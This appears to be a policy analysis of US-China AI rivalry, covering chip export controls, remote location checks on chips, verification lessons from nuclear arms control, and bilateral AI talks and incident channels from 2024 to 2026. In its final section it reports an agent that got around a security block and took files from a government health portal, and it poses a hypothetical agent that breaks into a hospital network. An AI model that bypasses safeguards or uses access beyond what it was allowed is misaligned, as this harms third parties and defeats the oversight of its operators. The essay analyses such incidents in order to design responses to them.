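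Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that the effect of information depends on how decisive winning is. A developer that believes losing would be a catastrophe could therefore hurry if it relied on the 3 per cent figure, while an American company with the same belief could conclude from the nine-month figure that it had time for more testing. In Armstrong's model, though, the teams can neither agree to stop nor check each other's precautions, which is what governments would want better measurements for.

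James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the main argument on the other side. Two states can fight because both are optimistic about winning, and they may stay optimistic because each has private information and a reason to exaggerate its strength. In Powell's terms, suppose each state thinks it has a 0.60 chance of winning, and that fighting would lose it the equivalent of 0.05 of what they dispute. Each then demands at least 0.55, but the two demands add up to 1.10, which is more than there is to divide. If they agreed that the chances were 0.60 and 0.40, they would demand at least 0.55 and 0.35, and could bargain over the remaining 0.10.

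Shared tests could help measure the gap, especially tests of open-weight models, which a rival can repeat instead of relying on the other side's claims. But benchmark scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, because they don't measure how many chips each country can run its models on or whether its armed forces can use the models.

A state's belief that it could still win the AI race may also help keep the peace. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. It adopts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, a rival that expected to lose would have reason to attack the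 leader's data centres before the system was finished. The belief that it might still win is one of the few things that could hold it back. If Beijing shared those assumptions, a trusted estimate that China was nine months behind and falling further could be more dangerous than the present uncertainty about the gap.

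## Export controls on AI chips and checks on where chips are

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, without first agreeing with China on who was ahead or by how much. It now also wants evidence that chips sold to other countries have stayed there and that Chinese companies are not using them remotely. Unlike B, which accepted limits in the hypothetical treaty, China has rejected the US restrictions from the start.

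### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year after the first rules, BIS replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

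BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The main limit in the 2023 rules was 4,800, so Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review.

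Chinese companies apparently found that they could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of advanced chip importers as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and limited how many chips many countries could receive. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

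On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule aimed at chip rental, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The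 Cloud* (2026).

The rule also covers chips sold abroad years ago. For example, a Malaysian data centre that bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers would now need a licence from the US government to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was a service its rules did not cover, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the agency now says its 2023 ban on exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China covered these rentals all along. A company that took careful legal advice in 2024 could therefore have learned in 2026 that it had been breaking the rules for two years.

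### Objections in Beijing and Washington

BIS presented the 2022 controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation, and the November rule also refers to threats to national security. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Proof that a hospital or a shop was using the chips could justify a sale if the United States only wanted to keep them from the Chinese army, but it would not help the buyer much if the United States wants to stay ahead in AI, because civilian companies also train frontier models.

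China disputes both its share of the chips and the authority behind the rules. It argues that the United States defines national security too broadly in order to hold back Chinese development, and in December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The United States answered that the organisation should not judge matters of national security. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, which came out three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

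China weakened its objection to American control over goods in other countries by trying the same thing. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended the measure the next month as part of a trade truce.

The US government is also divided. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences for some chips and ban sales of more powerful ones to countries of concern. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In November BIS (2026) unusually announced that its own rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took the wording as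 a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One would block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H200. By then, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200s it had licences for.

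These reversals create a commitment problem for the United States. If a Chinese company were offered H200s on the condition that inspectors could check them, it could not be confident that the next Congress, or the next adviser, would keep to the bargain. It might refuse for that reason alone, so a refusal would be weak evidence of what it meant to do with the chips.

### Timing a chip's reply

A data centre's owner can tell BIS where its chips are, and an inspector can visit and count them. Location verification is meant to check the chips' location remotely. During manufacture, each chip receives a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Later, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and uses a matching public key to confirm that this chip produced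 the signature. Since the random number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because signing, routers and indirect cable routes all add delay. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer by adding equipment. Over a direct radio link, the same delay would allow about 1,500 km, because radio waves travel about 50% faster in air than light does in fibre.

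A server in Singapore could check a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply through fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out mainland China and Hainan. A data centre in Hanoi would be harder to check because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server in the city would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could make a chip that really is there fail. Using several servers helps, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

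A slow reply proves very little, because network congestion can also cause one. A missing reply is even harder to interpret. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and 3 per cent of them break down or go for repair each year. An owner who secretly sold 100 to a buyer in China could list them among the 300 that had stopped responding. The server could not detect this, though an inspector who asked to see the broken chips might.

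The check also doesn't show who is using a chip or why. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that answers every challenge correctly and on time. To enforce the November rule, BIS needs to know who the customers are and who owns them, and it expects suppliers to get these records from the data centres. Even an accurate list of customers might leave out some large users. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres, it would have 3,500 without exceeding the limit at any of them. The rule does add together data centres that share computing work, but someone would have to discover that they were sharing it.

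Location checks are more useful against smuggling, though estimates of its scale differ widely. The research group C4ADS documented $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, while American authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS counted only the shipments it could trace, while the American estimate includes suspected smuggling that nobody has proved in court. Regular checks on chips in Southeast Asia could narrow the range, but they would miss chips that smugglers had already moved.

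### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills being added to the defence bill, would require checks of this kind. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Earlier that month, the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it, before the act becomes law.

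The Chip Security Act may not require anyone to check a chip's location by timing a signal. The March version let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic on-site audits, and gave it up to a year to impose one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objected that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the INF Treaty used short-notice inspections to deal with the same problem.

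Nvidia's position on tracking has changed quickly. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course track the chips, but never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. By then the software covered more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold.

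Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. Customers chose whether to install it, so it was unlikely to do much to stop smuggling, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The software checks a chip's location by comparing its response times with those expected from different places, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. It cannot switch a chip off.

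A separate function checks that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The chip signs measurements of its configuration and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, so it can't check many of the chips that smugglers are known to have moved.

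A server needs only a signature and a time to locate a chip, but Fleet Intelligence also reports how hard each chip is working, how much power it draws, how hot it gets and what faults it has. This data helps an owner manage a data centre, but a rival could use it to estimate when a large training run started and how long it lasted. Software that did only the location check would make the trade-off between transparency and security easier to manage.

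### The H20 in Beijing

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that it expected to resume selling the chip in China. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to have tracking functions. It also claimed American experts had said that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely.

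Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later it published a statement opposing kill switches in general, arguing that hackers would exploit them. The regulator published no technical evidence for its claim, and the Chinese government had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chip designers, and doubts about the H20 were useful in trade negotiations. In the following weeks, officials pressed companies to avoid the chip.

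Still, the suspicion was reasonable, whatever the regulator's motives. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for more than two months. According to Briefly, the location service that Nvidia introduced that December would rely on security functions in its chips from the Hopper generation onwards. The H20 is a Hopper chip. This does not contradict Nvidia's denial, because a documented function that works only if the owner installs some software is not a backdoor. But a buyer can test only the functions it knows about, and no Chinese laboratory could examine all of the H20's tens of billions of transistors and be sure that none responded to a secret command.

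Nvidia designs both the chip and the check, issues the certificates behind the chip's signatures, and runs the service that decides whether a chip has passed. It has published the source code of the program that customers install, so they can see what the program sends, but not whether the chip itself does anything else or whether the service applies the same standard to every customer. Nvidia is also subject to American law, so even a buyer who trusts the company has to consider what the US government might order it to do.

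The American government also has doubts about location checks. A chip's owner has it for years and could try to extract its private key in a laboratory. If this worked, a small device in Malaysia could answer challenges for a chip that was already in China, and the server would receive a valid signature on time. The government also depends on evidence from Nvidia, which profits from selling chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that C4ADS linked to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Huang may be right, but BIS needs a way to verify his claim.

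### Instruments that both sides can trust

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. A radiation detector could confirm that a closed container holds a warhead, but a full reading would also reveal the weapon's design. The host therefore has to trust that the device shows and stores nothing more than it should, which specialists call certification. The inspectors have to trust that its readings are accurate, which specialists call authentication. The host will worry that a device built by the inspectors hides a recorder, and the inspectors will worry that one built by the host always reports a warhead.

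Engineers have tried to meet both requirements with an information barrier, an electronic device that takes in the full reading but shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later designed one together. The two sides can also build several identical copies and open some of them at random. If 3 out of 10 copies contained a hidden recorder and the host took apart 5, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of missing all 3.

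This works only if the host can recognise a recorder when it sees one, so designers try to keep the devices simple. Researchers at Princeton University built an information barrier around a 1975 processor with only a few thousand transistors. Other people can examine every part of the processor, and its makers are very unlikely to have planned fifty years ago to cheat at warhead inspections. Buyers could not get the same assurance about H20 chips, however many they took apart.

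The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a related problem in 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, and the Reagan administration said, based on readings from distant seismometers, that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk transmits shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so explosions there register about 0.35 magnitude units higher than equal ones in Nevada. In a common formula, the estimated yield rises tenfold with every 0.75 magnitude units. Without a correction, a permitted Soviet test of 140 kilotons could therefore look like one of about 410 kilotons. American officials did correct for the difference in rock, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small.

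The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site, with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which depends on the yield. The Soviet government preferred seismometers. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists bring their equipment to one of its tests, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both countries also recorded the explosions with their own seismometers, so they could compare the methods on the same events. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

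The experiment did not require either country to rely on the other's instrument alone. Part of location verification could work the same way. China and the United States could each put a server in Singapore, send challenges to a chip and time its replies. The speed of light limits how quickly a reply can arrive, whichever country owns the server. If the two servers measured similar delays, neither government would have to take the other's word for the distance. But both would still depend on the key inside Nvidia's chip to identify which chip had answered.

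A small separate module could hold the key instead. The two countries could design it together, publish the design and open samples at random, as with an information barrier. This would largely solve the problem of trusting the signature, but the signature would show only where the module is. An owner could leave the module in Malaysia and ship the AI chip to China. To prevent this, the designers could make the chip stop working when the module is removed, but this would amount to the shutdown function that China's regulator complained about. They could instead use tamper-evident seals, but inspectors would have to visit to check them.

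Publishing the AI chip's own design would address more of China's suspicions. But Nvidia would have to give up its most valuable trade secrets, and Chinese designers could use them to build better chips, which the export controls are meant to prevent. A published design also would not prove that the factory had followed it. China would be unlikely to accept the manufacturer's confirmation as neutral, since most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

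A third country might run the checks on its own territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The Malaysian government could tell BIS only whether the numbers matched, which would keep customer details from the US government. But Malaysia has an interest in attracting data centres, which gives it a reason not to check too closely, so BIS would probably want to send its own auditors as well.

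China would still object to the rule even if the instruments were better. The 1974 treaty set the same limit for the United States and the Soviet Union, and in 1988 each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The chip controls limit China's access but not America's, and no Chinese server checks the chips in American data centres. China therefore has little reason to help build a device that would only enforce a limit it rejects. It would have more reason if the device also counted American chips, but that would require an agreement covering both China and the United States.

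## Talks on AI between the United States and China, 2024–2026

No agreement on AI chips covers both China and the United States, and neither government has promised the other any limit on developing AI. Since 2024 they have issued a short statement about nuclear weapons and promised regular talks and a channel for warning each other about accidents. They have been slow to arrange even these confidence-building measures, which are far less demanding than admitting inspectors to their data centres.

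### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and its global governance, according to the Chinese state television programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026). The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting. The White House said the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Two years later, the Geneva meeting was still the only round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

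On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that military AI called for prudence, and both governments published this. The commitment probably required little of either government, since neither was known to want a computer to decide when to launch its missiles. Neither can check the other's promise, because an inspector would have to examine the other country's nuclear command system, which is among the things a government would be least willing to show a rival.

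Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, and that Beijing often suspected American proposals for reducing risk of being disguised attempts to hold China back. Russia had resisted similar wording in international forums, so by agreeing China also risked a visible difference with Moscow.

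### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, beef, farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Two days after its release, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. By Trump's account, the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails," according to China-US Focus.

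The two governments may have reached an agreement even though the American account omits it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two accounts of the summit and found that Washington had publicized deals while Beijing had publicized a doctrine. The American account also included agreement on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not confirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. For these summits, a promise in both governments' written accounts is much better evidence of agreement than a promise in only one.

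Both governments have announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first AI talks under Trump. The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI that September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Sputnik reported that the White House announced the incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits on 25 September, with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives China's list of results, which contains the same items.

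The two lists use different terms for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, while the Chinese list kept "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about the difference, said China respected the American choice, though China did not adopt the term itself. The difference would matter if someone had to decide whether the dialogue covered an accident with an ordinary chatbot.

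Neither list covers how the channel will work. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said on the CCTV programme that he understood the channel was already running. But on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who had worked on the channel with Chinese officials, still spoke of an agreement to establish one.

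Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips took effect. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement.

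| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI risks | American concern about Chinese misuse; Chinese complaint about restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence in military AI | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing specific on AI | China: an agreement to hold a dialogue. Trump: talk of possible guardrails |
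| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with another round by or in November; an incident channel | United States: both leaders will use the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No written AI agreement | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

There has been no public report that officials held the November round of the dialogue as a separate session or that it produced anything, though they may have met quietly around the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but AsiaOne's report mentions only tariffs as unfinished business for that meeting.

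### Humans and military decisions

Bessent described two promises as if they were one. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. Read literally, the first promise would cover warship guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow, but the second probably would not. Without a text, nobody can tell which promise Xi accepted.

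*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even with a text, it would be hard to verify, because an air strike that an officer chose can look the same from outside as one that a computer chose. An officer's involvement may not mean much either. According to the CCTV programme, which cited CNN, an American patrol was preparing to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report said it carried nuclear material. Humans were involved throughout, but only an officer's second look at the report revealed that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

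Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI in order to decide faster than its enemies. He thought commanders under wartime pressure would come to depend on machine recommendations unless someone defined which decisions humans must make. He also said researchers still lacked concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to write anything more precise than Bessent's summary.

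Multilateral declarations have not bound the two countries any more tightly. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the general statement from the first summit. In Seoul in 2024, the United States supported a more detailed statement, but China declined to endorse it. The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a non-binding declaration of 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, testing and clear chains of command. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed it, but the United States and China did not.

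Delegates said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. It is less clear why Washington and Beijing refused. Fear of being caught in a violation is unlikely to have been a reason, because the declaration had no inspectors or penalties.

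*AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) proposes a narrower measure, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the rules that American and Soviet ships followed from 1972. When a drone meets a foreign ship, such rules would govern the drone's actions, which the ship's crew can see, and not how its software chose them.

### Why restraint can look like a trap

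The suspicion that Sullivan described is understandable from China's position. If American models are seven months ahead and the United States proposes that both countries pause training their most capable models, an equal pause would preserve that lead. If the chip controls stay in place during the pause, China also loses time in which it hoped to catch up by other means. As with State A's ratio of 10 to 6, China cannot tell from the proposal whether the United States is worried about safety or wants to stay ahead.

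Most Chinese writers do not respond to this by rejecting talks. Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Li argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that the two countries are level at the front of AI development, so they meet the new dangers first and should discuss them. Li accepts that they will compete, but wants each to rely on its own innovation instead of cutting the other's supply chain. Li also wants both to restrict military uses and keep crisis channels open, and calls for a multilateral framework to limit the rivalry's intensity. Li asks that nobody use safety standards as weapons.

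After the September summit, Li wrote that everyone sped up as calls to slow AI development grew louder, because nobody would stop alone and risk losing ground in computing, military AI or industrial standards. The Dutch minister's dilemma was the same. But few in Washington would accept Li's conclusion that responsible countries do not use core technology as a bargaining chip or stretch national security to block the supply of AI technology. On this view, the chip controls are part of the danger, and a safety agreement that did not address them would be incomplete.

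A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warned against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and the movement of researchers as security matters. If the two governments agreed that open-weight models were dangerous, for example, Chinese companies would lose their main way of winning foreign users, and closed American models would face less competition. The Chinese foreign ministry has continued to call for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China would have more allies there than in bilateral talks with the United States.

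CICIR's Liu Chong made the most specific Chinese proposal, days after the September summit. Choi summarised it from the South China Morning Post in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu wants the two countries to start with shared terms for risk, agreeing on how much independent action makes a model dangerously autonomous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He would rather have a system that adjusts as the risks change than fixed red lines, because the technology moves too quickly for anyone to say where safety ends. Under his proposal, neither country would have to copy the other's industrial policy or hand over its core technology or its models' parameters, and the arrangement should survive even if the competition gets worse.

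He also argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of the most advanced American models are closed. This departs from Chinese officials' long-standing argument that transparency about nuclear weapons favours the stronger side, but it fits China's view that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should cut theirs first.

Liu Chong's request has some merit, since outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models more freely than closed American ones. But Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders cannot learn about accidents in training from open weights. The request would also serve Chinese interests, because if American developers disclosed when and why they thought training should stop, Chinese developers would learn what the strongest unreleased models could do. An American official could see the proposal as a trap for the same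 reason that a Chinese official distrusts a pause.

American officials worry about losing the lead. At his press conference after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that September's modest results might be near the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Bessent describes the American position in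 similar terms, so the two sides understand each other reasonably well here, though they disagree about whether the arrangement is fair.

Sullivan gave further reasons why AI is harder than nuclear arms control. Private companies build the technology in the United States, and they compete with one another, so a government cannot simply make promises on their behalf. The dangers come from criminals and the models themselves as well as from the rival state. But some of those dangers give the two governments a common interest, because neither gains if a third party uses a model to make a pathogen, whichever government is ahead in AI. Xiao argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that instability from AI-assisted hacking or biological research in one country can quickly spread to others.

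### Rules for ships and aircraft

The two armed forces have argued about safety and legitimacy before. American ships and aircraft collect intelligence near China's coast, in waters and airspace that the United States considers open to everyone. China sees these missions as a threat and wants them to stop. In January 1998 the two governments agreed to hold regular meetings on safety at sea. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 km from Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days.

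American officers wanted to discuss how the two sides could operate safely near each other, while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss why the Americans were there at all. If close surveillance becomes safer, the United States has less reason to cut back on it, and China might seem to accept that such encounters will continue if it signs rules for them. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. The next day China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

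China did sign rules in November 2014, covering encounters between ships, and the two sides added rules for aircraft a year later. The 2014 text included a reservation that it did not affect either side's policy on military activities in the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. State B could have made a similar reservation before admitting inspectors. The reservation allowed China to sign, but it did not end the dispute. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China blames the American flights. In August 2022, as tension rose over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, China also cancelled the maritime safety talks in protest.

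The American and Chinese armed forces agreed in September 2026 to sign another memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The record since 1998 suggests that signing it will matter less than whether China sees an advantage in answering the next time aircraft collide.

### One incident, from detection to reply

The AI incident channel may avoid this problem, at least for some incidents. According to the CCTV programme, an OpenAI agent gathering health data in Australia in June 2026 hit a security block, found a way around it and entered a government health portal, where it took internal files and tried to write to the server. The programme also reported that OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. Suppose a similar agent, during a test at an American company, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and the hospital's appointment system stops working.

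The first step is to decide whether this incident is serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and he also used a hospital as his example. The company's government would report the break-in under Triolo's trigger, but under Chan's it might wait until the appointments stopped. Waiting would spare both sides many trivial messages, but the hospital would lose hours in which it could have disconnected its servers.

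The American government also has to know about serious incidents at its own AI companies. Triolo said that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report such incidents domestically. A company that has just lost control of an agent has to consider its lawyers, customers and competitors, and may prefer to understand what happened before telling anyone.

A useful message would give the network addresses the agent is using, when it got in, which systems it has touched and what the company is doing to stop it. It would also say that nobody ordered the attack. Chinese technicians can compare the addresses and times with the hospital's records within minutes. They can't check whether anyone ordered the attack, and a government that had ordered it would have every reason to deny it.

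Suppose Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to the United States and think there is a 30 per cent chance that it was deliberate. They expect the American government to send a warning after 90 per cent of genuine accidents, and a false one after half of its deliberate attacks. A warning lowers their estimate only to about 19 per cent, because it might be a lie, while silence raises it to about 68 per cent. But if American companies report so few accidents that the government can warn China about only half of them, a warning is as likely after an accident as after a deliberate attack, and the estimate stays at 30 per cent whether or not a warning arrives. China would then learn nothing about intent from the channel even though it was working as designed, but the addresses would still help the hospital.

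The message should go to people who can act on it. Triolo suggested technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or in new bodies, which seems right for an incident at a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or equally critical infrastructure should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Someone would have to sort the messages, because leaders who were told about every broken appointment system might ignore a serious warning.

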